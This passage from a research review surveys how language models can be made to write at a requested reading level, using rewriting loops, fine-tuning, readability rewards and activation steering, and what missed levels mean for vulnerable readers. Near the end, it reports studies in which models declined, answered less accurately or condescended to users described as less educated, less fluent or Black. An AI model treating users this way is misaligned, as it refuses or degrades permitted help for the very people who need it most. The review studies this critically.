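Choosing among many drafts usually takes more computation than revising one. The loop by Shimada and colleagues wrote about 1.9 drafts per text on average, judging by how many texts needed each round of revision. Their other system always wrote 48 and lowered the level error from 0.245 to 0.158. A publisher preparing a leaflet once for thousands of patients could easily justify the extra drafts. In a live chat, the patient would have to wait for them, and Hayakawa and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for simplifying text in real time.

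### What the loops reveal about the models

These prompt-based loops produced text that scored at the requested level, which a single instruction often failed to do, and they did so without changing any model's weights. Models that miss a requested level can therefore often produce text that scores at that level, and the difficulty is getting them to do so reliably from one request.

These results don't show that the models understand what the level means. In the winning system, the models wrote texts at many levels and a classifier chose among them. In the loop by Zhou and colleagues, code identified what was wrong with each passage, leaving the model simpler jobs such as replacing difficult words.

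The results are consistent with the idea that models can't gauge reading level, but they don't prove it. GPT-5 corrected 54 of its 71 misses after feedback, but it might have corrected some of them by simply trying again. The first revision fixed 31 of the 71 (44%), a lower success rate than the 64.5% for first drafts, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the missed texts were presumably harder. To find out what the feedback contributes, researchers would need to give the model the same number of attempts at the same texts without telling it the measured level, then have a person rather than the classifier judge the results.

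## Training and steering models to hold a reading level

A rewriting loop leaves the model unchanged, so every text needs extra drafts. Training and steering are meant to get the first draft right. Developers can fine-tune a model on texts whose reading level they know, reward it for reaching a target level, or steer it by adjusting its internal calculations while it writes. Fine-tuning and rewards have improved control in small models, while results for steering are mixed. Almost nobody has checked whether any of these methods holds a reading level through a conversation.

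### Fine-tuning on texts of known level

The simplest training data pairs a request that names a grade with a text at that grade. Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MedReadCtrl*, tuned Llama 3 8B in this way on three tasks: simplifying a text, paraphrasing it, and writing a sentence that follows from it. They then requested each grade from 1 to 12 and measured the average miss, in grades, using Flesch-Kincaid, ARI, Coleman-Liau and Gunning Fog:

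| Medical texts | Part of the training data? | Tuned Llama 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReadMe | Yes | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| MTSamples | No | 1.74 | 1.91 |
| MedNLI | Yes | 2.88 | 3.57 |
| Average of the three | | 2.00 | 2.36 |

The tuned model also missed the requested grade by less than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 did. It beat GPT-4 by only about a third of a grade, and it still missed by two grades on average, so a request for sixth grade could easily produce text at grade 4 or 8. The improvement was much larger over untuned Llama, which wrote at nearly the same level whatever grade the prompt named.

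In comparisons with GPT-4, experts preferred the tuned model's text 71.7% of the time and GPT-4's 23.3% of the time. The gap was widest for the easiest texts. At grade 2, the tuned model averaged about 4.3 out of 5 for clarity and GPT-4 about 2.9. The tuned model also scored slightly higher for accuracy at that grade.

*Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026) deals with open questions such as "What is gravity?", where the model has no source text to simplify. The researchers used models to generate about 550 questions in each of 54 school subjects. Llama 3.1 70B then answered every question 54 times, with prompts that combined six audiences with nine limits on sentence length. The researchers sorted the answers by measured reading level, so an answer that missed the level in its prompt could still serve as an example of another level.

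To sort the answers, they combined seven readability formulas in three groups. One group uses lists of easy words (Dale-Chall and Spache), another uses sentence and word length (Flesch Reading Ease, Flesch-Kincaid and Coleman-Liau), and the last gives weight to words with many syllables (Linsear Write and Gunning Fog). Each formula puts a text in one of six bands: grades 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–9, 10–12, or college and above. The bands then combine like this:

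1. If the formulas in a group agree on a band, the group votes for it. If they disagree, the group votes for the lowest band that any of them gave.
2. If two groups vote for the same band, the text gets that label. Otherwise it gets the middle one of the three votes.

Voting for the lowest band makes the labels lenient. For example, ChatGPT's simplified breast surgery guides scored 5.8 on Flesch-Kincaid and 11.1 on Coleman-Liau, and under this rule the higher score would not affect the group's vote.

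Oh and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of GPT-4o mini, one for each reading-level band. On average, the share of answers in the right band was 35.64 percentage points higher than with prompting. The researchers used the same seven formulas to sort the training data and score the answers, so some of that gain may come from the models learning the formulas' quirks. The answers also moved closer to the target on the Automated Readability Index (ARI), which wasn't used in the sorting, but ARI also relies on word and sentence length, so it isn't a fully independent check. On multiple-choice science questions, the tuned models did about as well as the original.

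The study also had 208 human participants, all high school graduates and most of them university students. In one survey, 108 people ranked six answers to the same question by difficulty, and their rankings agreed closely with the intended order (Kendall's tau of 0.76). This shows that adults can tell the levels apart, but not that a first grader could follow the easiest one. One participant gave the lowest mark for comprehensibility to a clear explanation of a computer networking concept, because young children would struggle with the idea itself. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method adjusts the language but doesn't fully address the difficulty of the concept.

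### Control tokens and the need for variety

Training six models is cumbersome if users want many different levels. A control token, a short tag that gives the model a value to aim for, lets one model write at all of them. In *Taming CATS*, Hubarava and Gao (2026) put the tag at the start of the answer. It contains the name of a formula and a number, such as a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 5. During training, the number is the measured grade of a simplification from the dataset, so the model can learn what kind of text follows each number.

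Training with reading-level tags works only if the levels vary. If every simplified text in the training data were at grade 7, the model could do well in training by always writing at grade 7 and ignoring the tag. Hubarava and Gao saw this problem when they used tags for length. In three of their four datasets, the simplified sentences were about as long as the originals, so the models had few examples of shortening and mostly failed to learn it. Reading level varied more in the same data, and the models learned to control it more consistently.

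A small average error can hide this failure. On texts from public administration, the tuned Qwen3 8B missed the requested length ratio by an average of only 0.04, but a model that copies the original sentence would also miss by very little if nearly every target is close to 1.0.

The same model's average error in Flesch-Kincaid grade was 1.0 on public administration texts and between 2.2 and 2.4 on medical, encyclopedic and news texts. Its outputs tended to be easier than the original but harder than the target. The news articles had the widest spread of levels, because editors had rewritten them for several school grades, but the error on them was still above 2, so variety alone doesn't guarantee precise control. The news texts were also whole documents, while the other datasets contained single sentences.

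Hubarava and Gao report that tuning consistently improved on the untuned Llama models, but their figures for the Flesch-Kincaid target are mixed. The error fell in three of the seven comparisons with a usable baseline and rose in the other four. The largest fall was from 6.5 grades to 2.2, for Llama 8B on public administration texts. One of the four rises looks like the result of a copying mistake, because the baseline scores for Llama 8B on news are identical to those on Wikipedia text.

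They also tried removing training pairs in which the "simple" version didn't score as easier on every readability formula. This cut the data by 10% to 30% and often made control worse. On public administration texts, Qwen3 8B's error rose from 1.0 to 2.6. The model had apparently learned something about levels from the discarded pairs, or too little data remained.

### Learning from drafts that missed

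Preference training gives a model a better and a worse answer in each example, whereas fine-tuning on good examples never shows it an answer that misses the target reading level. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, argued that direct preference optimisation can't tune reading level precisely without costly human labelling, and proposed adding readability as a separate numerical reward.

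*CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the labels needn't be expensive. An 8-billion-parameter YandexGPT model wrote up to seven drafts for each text and level, and a program that estimates CEFR levels picked the better and worse ones. The untuned model hit the requested level about 52% of the time. Fine-tuning on the better drafts alone raised this to 65% at most, while the best model trained on pairs of better and worse drafts reached 87%.

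The choice of worse drafts mattered a lot. In one version, the worse draft for B1 was always the simplest available, so the model learned to make B1 text harder but not how hard was too hard. On science texts, its hit rate at B1 fell from 74% before training to 10%. When about 30% of the worse drafts were harder than the better ones, the rate recovered to 59%. A larger training set that included science texts and a more even mix of errors raised it to 81%.

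At A1, the lowest level, the text lost information. One passage explained that builders put apartment houses close together because city land was expensive. The A2 version kept this reasoning, but the A1 version said that the city was expensive and the houses were close together, without connecting the two or mentioning land.

The program that chose the drafts also graded the final texts, and in tests its estimates were off by half a level on average. A human annotator found that 45 of 60 texts had grammar at the right level. This result is more independent, but it comes from only one person.

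### Rewarding the formula's result

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) argues that this suits reading level better than fine-tuning because it can optimise the readability score directly, whereas fine-tuning mainly copies the surface style of its examples.

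Qiu and colleagues tried it on health questions with this reward:

Reward = −(α × distance from grade 6 + β × percentage of medical terms + γ × triviality)

Triviality is 1 if the answer is trivial and 0 otherwise, and α, β and γ set the weight of each penalty. An answer at grade 4 gets the same reading-level penalty as one at grade 8. The training data was 36,060 health questions without answers, which are much easier to collect than matched texts at several reading levels.

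Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write a group of answers to each question, then trains it to favour those that score better than the rest. Ordinary GRPO applies an answer's score equally to every token. Qiu and colleagues also built a token-adapted version, which varies each token's share of the score according to where medical terms appear. A poor score can therefore count more heavily against a word such as "hypoxia" than against the ordinary words around it.

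On average, the token-adapted versions lowered the reading grade by 41.4% and the share of medical terms by 73.3% compared with the original models. A percentage cut is an odd measure of success when the target is a fixed grade. An answer at grade 9 needs to fall by only a third to reach grade 6, and a larger cut would overshoot. BioMistral 7B overshot in this way, with answers falling to around grade 4 on some types of question.

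The other two models ended up close to the target. Here they are beside the same models when researchers only prompted them for simple answers. Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions that another model could solve from the answer:

| Model | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Medical terms | Accuracy: advice | Facts | Definitions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 5.2 to 6.6 | 2.7% to 4.1% | 73.0% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 82.6% |
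| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 5.4 to 6.1 | 1.4% to 2.3% | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.1% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 3.6 to 5.0 | 2.3% to 3.7% | 69.8% | 69.2% | 85.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | 5.1 to 6.3 | 0.8% to 1.7% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

Training made Llama's answers less informative than prompting did, but it made Qwen's more informative on all four types of question. Qwen's prompted answers had been simpler than the target, and training raised them to about grade 6, which leaves more room for content. The prompt also seems to have set a 50-word limit, which would have lowered the informativeness scores of the prompted answers. Even so, trained Qwen was less accurate on all four types of question than the original model was when not asked to simplify.

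### Five classes of drug become one

Qiu and colleagues give an example of the detail lost in training. The original model's answer about cholesterol drugs covered statins, bile-acid sequestrants, fibrates, niacin and PCSK9 inhibitors. After training, the model still named statins but merged the other classes into one general sentence. Similarly, its answer about alcohol use disorder still mentioned craving but lost other details.

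Three invented answers show why the reward encourages this. The grades count "PCSK9" as five syllables.

| Answer | Drug classes named | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Distance from grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that lower cholesterol include statins, fibrates, niacin, bile-acid sequestrants and PCSK9 inhibitors. | 5 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| Statins are the most common drugs for high cholesterol. Your doctor may also try fibrates, niacin, a bile-acid drug or a PCSK9 drug. | 5 | 8.9 | 2.9 |
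| Statins can lower your cholesterol. Other drugs can help too. | 1 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

The last answer has the best reading grade and the smallest share of medical terms, so it would get the highest reward unless the check for trivial answers caught it. A patient whose doctor has just prescribed a fibrate would learn much more from the middle answer, but naming the other four classes does not raise the reward.

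The obvious remedy is to reward accuracy as well. Qiu and colleagues had a multiple-choice test that could score accuracy, but it needs reference answers, which the training questions lacked. Writing reliable answers to 36,060 health questions would remove much of the method's cost advantage. It might be cheaper to compare each simplified answer with the original model's full answer and penalise missing facts, but this would also penalise the model for leaving out any errors in the full answer.

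### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering leaves the training alone and changes the model's activations. Fuentes and Mueller used a form of it when they pushed activations towards "expert" and the answers became harder to read. To build a steering vector for simple language, researchers collect pairs of texts that differ mainly in difficulty and record the activations for each:

Steering vector = average of (activations for the simple text − activations for the complex text)

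New activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ sets the strength. A positive value pushes the text towards simple language, a negative value pushes it towards complex language, and zero has no effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, doesn't alter the weights and takes little computation.

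Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested whether steering vectors could control readability. They built the vectors from 100 pairs of texts and used them to steer 13 open models as they summarised chats, news and scientific papers. For the smallest Llama model, with a billion parameters, the average difficulty score of news summaries was 6.0 with a neutral prompt. It fell to 5.0 when the prompt asked for simple language and to 4.9 with a steering strength of 1. Doubling the strength raised the average to 5.4 and produced far more variation between summaries.

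At steering strengths above 2, models started to repeat themselves and invent facts, though steering for readability led to fewer invented facts than steering for sentiment. Prompting barely affected quality, and in larger models it controlled the text about as well as steering did. Combining the two had the strongest effect. None of the tests set a target grade, so they show that a vector can make text simpler or more complex, but not that it can hold text at a sixth-grade level.

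Precise reading levels may be hard to target with this method. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering tends to work better when the two sets of activations are clearly separate. Activations from simple and academic texts probably are, but those from sixth-grade and eighth-grade texts may overlap too much to give a useful direction. Researchers would then have to find the right λ by trial and error, perhaps separately for each topic.

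In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) adjusted the scores a model gives to candidates for the next token. They first counted how much more often each token appears in English texts at one level (elementary, intermediate or advanced) than at the other two. During generation, they added a fixed bonus to the scores of the tokens most typical of the requested level, but only if the model already gave those tokens a high probability. The best setting, a bonus of 1.5, makes each favoured token about 4.5 times as probable relative to tokens without the bonus. FUDGE, which Jin and colleagues used for beginners' Japanese, also adjusts next-token scores but needs a trained classifier, whereas this method needs only a table of counts.

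Llama 3.1 8B reached the requested level 84.5% of the time with the bonus and 37.1% of the time with a prompt. GPT-4o judged the levels, and there were only three, so guessing would give about 33%. The comparison is unfair to prompting because the models were base versions, which aren't trained to follow instructions.

### Writing a style into the weights

A developer can also make a steering direction permanent. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* describes how. The model processes 10,000 instructions twice, once normally and once with a system prompt that requests a style. The average difference in activations, scaled to length one, is the style direction r. The edit then changes the weight matrices W that write into the model's main stream of activations:

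New W = W + α × r × rᵀ × W

This multiplies the part of the output that already points along r by 1 + α. At α = 1.2, within the range that worked best, that part becomes 2.2 times as large. The edit can strengthen a style the model already has, but it can't create one. The paper reports that attempts to produce very specific characters gave inconsistent results.

The main tests covered eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. None is a reading level. The closest, "concise", limited the length of answers to 50 words. On average, Llama 3 8B kept to the style in 95% of answers after the edit and in 99% with an ordinary system prompt, although the paper's text describes the edit's adherence as substantially higher. The edit did better with two styles at once, at 92% to 95% compared with 75% for a prompt. It also lowered the quality score from 7.9 to 7.1 out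 of 10 and accuracy on a truthfulness test by about three percentage points.

In the paper's 40-turn test of a pessimistic style, the edited model kept the style in more than 98% of replies. The prompted model worked well until its instruction dropped out of the context window. A product that always keeps its system prompt in the window would avoid this failure, so the result is little evidence about gradual drift.

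In *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025) tried to make steering more selective. A single activation often mixes several features of the text, so changing it can affect more than intended. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent the activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero at any moment. They then averaged the features for each style and moved the model's features step by step towards the average for the style they wanted.

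Their test used Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, to write feedback on students' code. The styles were the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills that runs from remembering to creating. Steering moved the feedback towards the requested skill, and steering with the sparse features mixed styles less often than steering with the original activations. This isn't a test of reading level either, since feedback that asks a student to create something can use simple words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the training examples and judged the results, so a human teacher might classify the feedback differently.

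### How the routes compare

| Route | Data it needs | Calibration | Accuracy | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, including control tokens | Texts at many measured levels | Average miss of about 1 to 3 grades in the better models | Little loss found | Not tested |
| Preference pairs | Drafts ranked by a program | 87% at the right CEFR level | Content lost at A1 | Not tested |
| Readability reward | Questions and a formula | Averages within a grade of the target for two of three models | Facts lost compared with the original models | Not tested |
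| Steering vector | About 100 pairs of texts | Simpler or harder, with no target level | Falls at high strength | Not tested for reading level |
| Weight edit | 10,000 instructions and a style prompt | Not tested on reading level | Small loss | Up to 40 turns, for pessimism |

The calibration figures aren't directly comparable. Tran and colleagues measured how far answers typically were from the target grade, while Qiu and colleagues reported the average grade, and an average of 6 can come from answers at grades 3 and 9. The reward also had a single target, so that experiment doesn't show whether the trained models could still write at grade 10 on request.

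Changes to the weights persist through a long conversation because, unlike instructions, they can't drop out of the context window. The model may still drift from the reading level, since the earlier conversation also influences each reply. A control token, here a tag with a number that sets the reading level, could help. Software can insert the tag before every reply so the user doesn't have to repeat the request, and changing the number changes the level.

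Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot can't train or steer its model, but developers often can. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, for example, though steering usually requires a model whose weights are public. A hospital that always writes for the same patients could reasonably train a model for one reading level, provided someone checks what the answers leave out. A general chatbot gets requests for different levels, often within one conversation, so a model that takes the level as an input would suit it better.

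## What the misses mean for low-literacy, child and second-language readers

Text at the wrong level can confuse readers or leave them without information, but few researchers have measured these effects for text from chat models. Some studies show that certain readers understand hard text poorly. Others show that models write hard text, or that they give some users worse answers. Combining these findings is reasonable, but the resulting claim about harm is mostly an inference.

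### Adults with low literacy

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tests adults' skills about once a decade. Its *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026) analyses the latest results, from 2023. On average, 31% of adults scored at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy. The share was 13% in Japan, 24% in England, 37% in the United States and 61% in Chile. For literacy alone, the average was 26%, according to the OECD's *Literacy skills*.

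Adults at Level 1 can understand only short texts and organised lists where the information is clearly marked. Most adults with low skills can follow basic sentences, but with effort. A ten-paragraph answer may be too long for them even if every sentence is easy, and a readability formula wouldn't show this because it doesn't count total length. Weak numeracy is more common than weak literacy in England and the United States, so a patient might understand every word of a dosing instruction and still measure out the wrong amount.

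According to the report's first chapter, *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, the share of adults with low skills rose significantly in 11 of the 27 countries with comparable data, including the United States. Part of the rise reflects ageing populations and more residents born abroad.

There is good evidence that easier text helps, though it is much older than chatbots. *Challenges of using generative artificial intelligence for diabetes patient education* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of "students" who could understand a diabetes foot-care text unaided rose from less than 20% to more than 60% after the text went from grade 11 to grade 6. The paper cites a skin disease paper for this, but the figures match the previous entry in its reference list, *Low-Literacy* (Overland and colleagues, 1993), which tested patients and found 60%, not more.

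Overland and colleagues recruited 85 people with diabetes who were proficient in English. Each read a grade 6 text and was randomly assigned another at grade 9 or grade 11. They measured the grades with SMOG, the formula that counts long words. They measured comprehension with a cloze test, in which readers fill in words missing from a passage, as in "Check your feet every ___ for cuts."

| Text | Average cloze score | Patients who could understand it unaided |
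|---|---|---|
| Grade 6 | 59.5 | 60% |
| Grade 9 | 45.8 | 21% |
| Grade 11 | 46.8 | 19% |

The grade 6 text also narrowed the gap between patients. With the harder texts, people understood less if they had left school early, seldom read, preferred tabloids or came from a non-English-speaking background. Two of those four factors made no difference with the grade 6 text.

However, the researchers compared three different texts rather than simplifying one leaflet step by step. The two harder texts already existed, while the team wrote the easy one for the study, so it may have been better in ways that SMOG doesn't measure. The grade 9 text did no better than the grade 11 one, which suggests that a lower score alone isn't enough. Four patients in ten still couldn't manage the grade 6 text by themselves.

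*Effects of evidence-based strategies to reduce the socioeconomic gradient of uptake* describes how other health researchers developed a leaflet on bowel cancer screening for people with low literacy or numeracy. They first interviewed people to find the parts of the standard booklet that readers might misunderstand. In a primary-care trial, people understood the new leaflet better than the standard information.

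Some people can't read text at any reading level. In *Outcome of illustrated information leaflet on correct usage of asthma-metered dose inhaler*, only one of 55 patients said they understood the text of the manufacturer's leaflet, and 32 said they hadn't read it because they couldn't read. With an illustrated leaflet made for the study, 26 said they understood the text and 48 the pictures. These are self-reports, not test results, but they suggest that a chatbot that replies only in writing can't serve everyone by using shorter words.

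None of these experiments used text from a chat model. Wang and colleagues tested chatbot answers, but two trained raters judged them and no patients read them. In January 2026, the researchers asked ten chatbots 20 diabetes questions without requesting a reading level. The median score was 76.9% for understandability but only 20% for actionability. Some of the questions, such as which type of diabetes is most common, don't call for any action, so the actionability score makes the answers look worse than they were. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such scores don't directly measure what patients understand or do.

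Studies have found that many people understand hard health text poorly. A patient who asks for a sixth-grade reading level and gets a ninth-grade one could plausibly lose much of the benefit she wanted, but nobody has tested this with model-written text.

The harm also depends on what she would have read instead. *Perceived inequalities and cultural inclusivity in UK Breast Cancer Information and Care* reports that 312 leaflets from Britain's National Health Service had an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9.4, although the service recommends a reading age of 9 to 11, or roughly fourth to fifth grade. A new leaflet that clinicians wrote with the help of a language model scored 7.4, which is still above the recommended level but two grades easier than the average official leaflet.

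### Easy-to-Read needs its readers

Writers of Easy-to-Read text can't rely on their own sense of what is hard, because the intended readers differ from other groups and from each other. Moreno and Martínez describe an experiment in which 25 older adults and 25 people with intellectual disabilities marked the difficult words in specialised texts. The older adults tended to mark more. When both groups then judged possible replacements, the older adults rejected every suggestion in 16.6% of cases, compared with 7.6% for people with intellectual disabilities.

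Experts are an imperfect substitute for the readers themselves. When three linguists labelled difficult words in a collection of 260 documents, they agreed only moderately on single words (kappa of 0.52). A program trained on their labels would learn one set of expert opinions about difficulty, but the people it is meant to help may have trouble with other words.

The CLEARS 2025 competition shows how much automatic scoring can miss. Its organisers asked teams to rewrite Spanish news from towns in the province of Alicante in both plain language and Easy-to-Read. The collection had 3,000 articles, each with a reference version in each format, and the teams' systems had to rewrite 900 of them. The organisers scored the results on similarity to the references and on the Fernández Huerta readability formula.

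These scores could show whether a rewrite stayed close to the reference and used short words and sentences, but not whether anyone understood it. Ayesh, Gutiérrez-Rolón and Alva-Manchego (2025), whose team came third in plain language and second in Easy-to-Read, point out in *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* that the scores also ignored layout and the division of sentences into separate lines. Both are central to Easy-to-Read.

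In the samples they checked, the plain-language references averaged about 80.8 on the readability formula and the Easy-to-Read references 79.7. Easy-to-Read is supposed to be the stricter format, but it scored as very slightly harder to read, so the formula didn't measure whatever distinguishes the two.

The formula wasn't a stable measure either. Ayesh and colleagues calculated an average of 91.7 for their plain-language entry, but the official score was 78.8. They don't explain the difference, though the two programs may have counted syllables or sentences differently.

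Similarity is also a questionable guide when the format's rules call for changes. In an early test, a small Llama model replaced "2000 people" with "many people", which Ayesh and colleagues counted as a factual problem. But under Inclusion Europe's rules, writers should prefer words such as "many" to percentages. Whether the number matters depends on what readers need it for, which only they can judge. Someone reading about a town festival can probably do without it, but someone deciding whether to go into a crowd may need it.

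### Children

A child seldom starts a question by giving her age. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested how much this matters. Their benchmark, KIDBench, came out in May and contains 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, on topics such as bullying, health and online privacy. They gave each question to 13 models in three ways, and a model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5:

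| Sign that a child is asking | Example | Average gain over no sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?" | |
| A hint | The same question, after a story about praising a school friend's drawing | 0.89 |
| A stated age | The first question, with an instruction that the user is aged 7 to 11 | 1.67 |

Every model scored higher with a hint that the user was a child than with no sign of one, and higher still with a stated age. Without any sign of a child, the models' averages ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. With a stated age, all of them scored above 3.8, and the best, Qwen 3.6 27B, reached 4.98. Models can therefore adapt to a child when given this information, and stating it directly works better than hinting.

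KIDBench measures child safety and suitability, not reading level. The judge scored six qualities: safe content, suitability for the child's stage of development, emotional support, moral guidance, sensible limits and fit with the child's culture. Only the second is directly about language. An answer to "How are babies made?" could use very short words and get a low reading grade, but score poorly on KIDBench because it gives a seven-year-old adult sexual detail. Arif and colleagues report gains across the qualities, so the language probably did improve, but a rise of 1.67 points can't be converted into school grades.

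When questions gave no sign that a child was asking, the judge also rated 88% of the answers a poor match for a child's development. The models had no way to know who was asking, so the figure is better evidence of what children get from a general chatbot without supervision than of a failure to follow instructions. An adult who asked the same question might be irritated by an answer written for an eight-year-old, particularly if it recommended talking to a grown-up.

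A child psychologist and another reviewer trained in psychology considered the questions realistic, but no children read the answers. The commercial models were also smaller, cheaper ones such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In longer simulated conversations, scores fell by as much as 0.96 points, similar to the drift researchers found in language tutoring.

A model can miss a requested first-grade score and still write close to the level of what first graders read. *Vernacular?* (2024) tested five older models on questions such as "What is the water cycle?", asking for at least 200 words at a first-grade level on the Flesch-Kincaid scale. The answers averaged 3.2 for GPT-4o, 3.4 for GPT-4, 4.1 for Mistral 7B, 5.3 for GPT-3.5 and 6.0 for Llama 3, so even GPT-4o was about two grades above the level requested. But ten stories from a publisher of first-grade reading exercises averaged 2.6,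 which puts GPT-4o only about half a grade above material that first graders read and Llama 3 more than three grades above it.

The evidence that children get worse answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they learn less as a result. EduAdapt reports weak answers for the youngest pupils, and ELI-Why reports that explanations meant for elementary pupils were too hard. A child who gets such an answer could plausibly give up or pick up a wrong idea. Researchers would have to question children afterwards to find out, and none of these studies did.

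### Second-language users

People who use a chatbot in a second language may want text they can read, help with writing, or both. Some are also low-literacy readers. Migrants make up 38% of the OECD's "struggling readers" on average, and more than 80% in Norway and Sweden. The OECD's *Do countries face different low skill challenges* attributes their slow and inaccurate reading mostly to the language barrier.

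The most direct evidence on reading is still a small study by Jin and colleagues, in which students of Japanese often couldn't follow a model's replies. The learners reported what they understood, so the study comes closer to measuring harm than any readability score does.

The largest test for writing tasks is FABLE, a dataset from *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026). It tests whether a model gives a worse answer when the request is in weaker English. The requests are real ones that people typed to chatbots in Chinese, asking for help with writing tasks such as emails, summaries and stories. A Qwen model translated each request into English several times, at different levels of skill. The researchers controlled five aspects of the English on a scale from 1 to 4: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation).

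This produced 190,911 versions. The researchers gave the same 5,000 to each of 34 open models, and another model scored the quality of the answers from 1 to 5. Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each one-point rise in one aspect of the request. The differences were largest for content and mechanics. If the steps are equal, going from the lowest to the highest level on one aspect would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

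The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but they tended to match the request's vocabulary and organisation. A request in simple words therefore got an answer in simpler words. A simpler answer may suit a learner who has to read it, but it works against an applicant who wants a polished letter to an employer.

FABLE's design may partly explain its effects. A model wrote the requests to imitate weak English, and real learners make other mistakes. "Content" includes how fully the writer develops an idea, so a low score can mean that the request left something out. The judge also saw a complete translation of the original, and may have marked an answer down for missing a detail that the weak request never mentioned. When two people scored a sample of answers, the judge's scores correlated only moderately with theirs, at 0.55. None of the requests was designed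 to test reading level, so the results concern unequal answer quality rather than missed instructions.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens scored only the first answer. They argue that even if a less fluent user can eventually get an equally good one, the extra turns are an "equity cost". That seems right, but they didn't measure how many turns it takes.

Earlier work found larger problems when users described themselves. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, summarise an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who put short biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B gave fewer correct answers when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States. They also declined to answer these users more often and sometimes replied condescendingly. A wrong answer to a factual question is a clearer harm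 than a missed reading level, because judging it doesn't require deciding which level was right. However, those models are now old, and the users were invented.

Haq and Saldías tested whether a dialect has the same effect as a stated identity. They asked two small open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia, on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user claimed to be a Black, Singaporean or white man who worked as a sales executive. In others the user gave no biography but wrote the request in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

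After adjusting for the difficulty of each opening, Gemma 3 12B failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for the self-described Black user than for the white one. Qwen never failed. When the prompt used a dialect instead of a biography, Gemma's failures almost disappeared. Both models' answers were then slightly closer to Wikipedia's text and a little more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion.

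Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals, which makes it doubtful that the cause was safety filters reacting to words such as "Black", as Haq and Saldías claim. The rest were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt, so the extra sentence about the user's job may have confused the model. That sentence can't explain the gap between Black and white users, whose prompts differed in a single word, but it could explain much of the gap between stated identity and dialect. The experiment didn't vary education or fluency, so it can't confirm or overturn the earlier results for less educated or less fluent users.

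Models may also overlook evidence of how well a bilingual user knows each language. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave two small models invented conversations that revealed each user's skill in Korean and English. Each conversation ended with a question that mixed the two languages, and the models mostly answered in whichever language dominated it. When the question was mainly in Korean and the user was an English speaker with limited Korean, the EXAONE model gave a suitable answer only about 2% of the time. The researchers had decided in advance what counted as suitable, but bilingual people shown the same kind of user agreed with their rule in 81% of choices.

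A user can avoid this problem by asking for an answer in English, but only if she knows she can ask. She may also have mixed the languages because she was practising her Korean.

### The risk of simplifying for a presumed group

A model that worked out who was asking and simplified automatically could leave these readers worse off. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which simplifying patient information removed up to 83% of the important content, and Qiu and colleagues' health models lost facts when training rewarded easier text. In KIDBench, a hint that the user was a child improved the answers overall but raised the share with factual errors from 3.4% to 7.6%. Someone who never asked for a simpler answer would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

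Group membership is also a poor guide to what a person can understand. The OECD used a short interview in 43 languages for people who couldn't take its full survey because of a language barrier, and 31% of them had education beyond secondary school. A newly arrived engineer may need common words and short sentences, but she doesn't need percentages explained. Treating her weak English as weak reasoning would patronise her, much as the models did in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment.

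Stereotyping is a risk even when the user openly requests a style. *Vernacular?* also asked its five models for opinions in African American English, on subjects such as the police and marijuana. The models relied on exaggerated spellings such as "dey" and "fo sho", and Mistral 7B linked support for marijuana to Black communities. When given transcripts of real speakers as examples, the models used more of the dialect and often changed their opinions, but the stereotypes remained. Asking a model for its "beliefs" in a dialect encourages it to invent a character, so asking it to explain photosynthesis might have produced less stereotyping. Still, the result shows that a request about wording can also change the content.

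Models already make some of this adjustment without being asked. Fuentes and Mueller found that models tended to write easier text for users who said they had a low income. But income is a poor guide to how well a particular person reads. It is safer to set the level by what the user asks for, and to offer a choice when she hasn't asked. A short first answer with an offer of more detail would help many weak readers without the model having to guess who they are.

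### Is this an alignment gap?

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend. One reason to call a missed reading level an alignment gap is that the request is explicit. A patient who types "sixth grade" has stated what she wants, and no other goal or safety rule conflicts with it.

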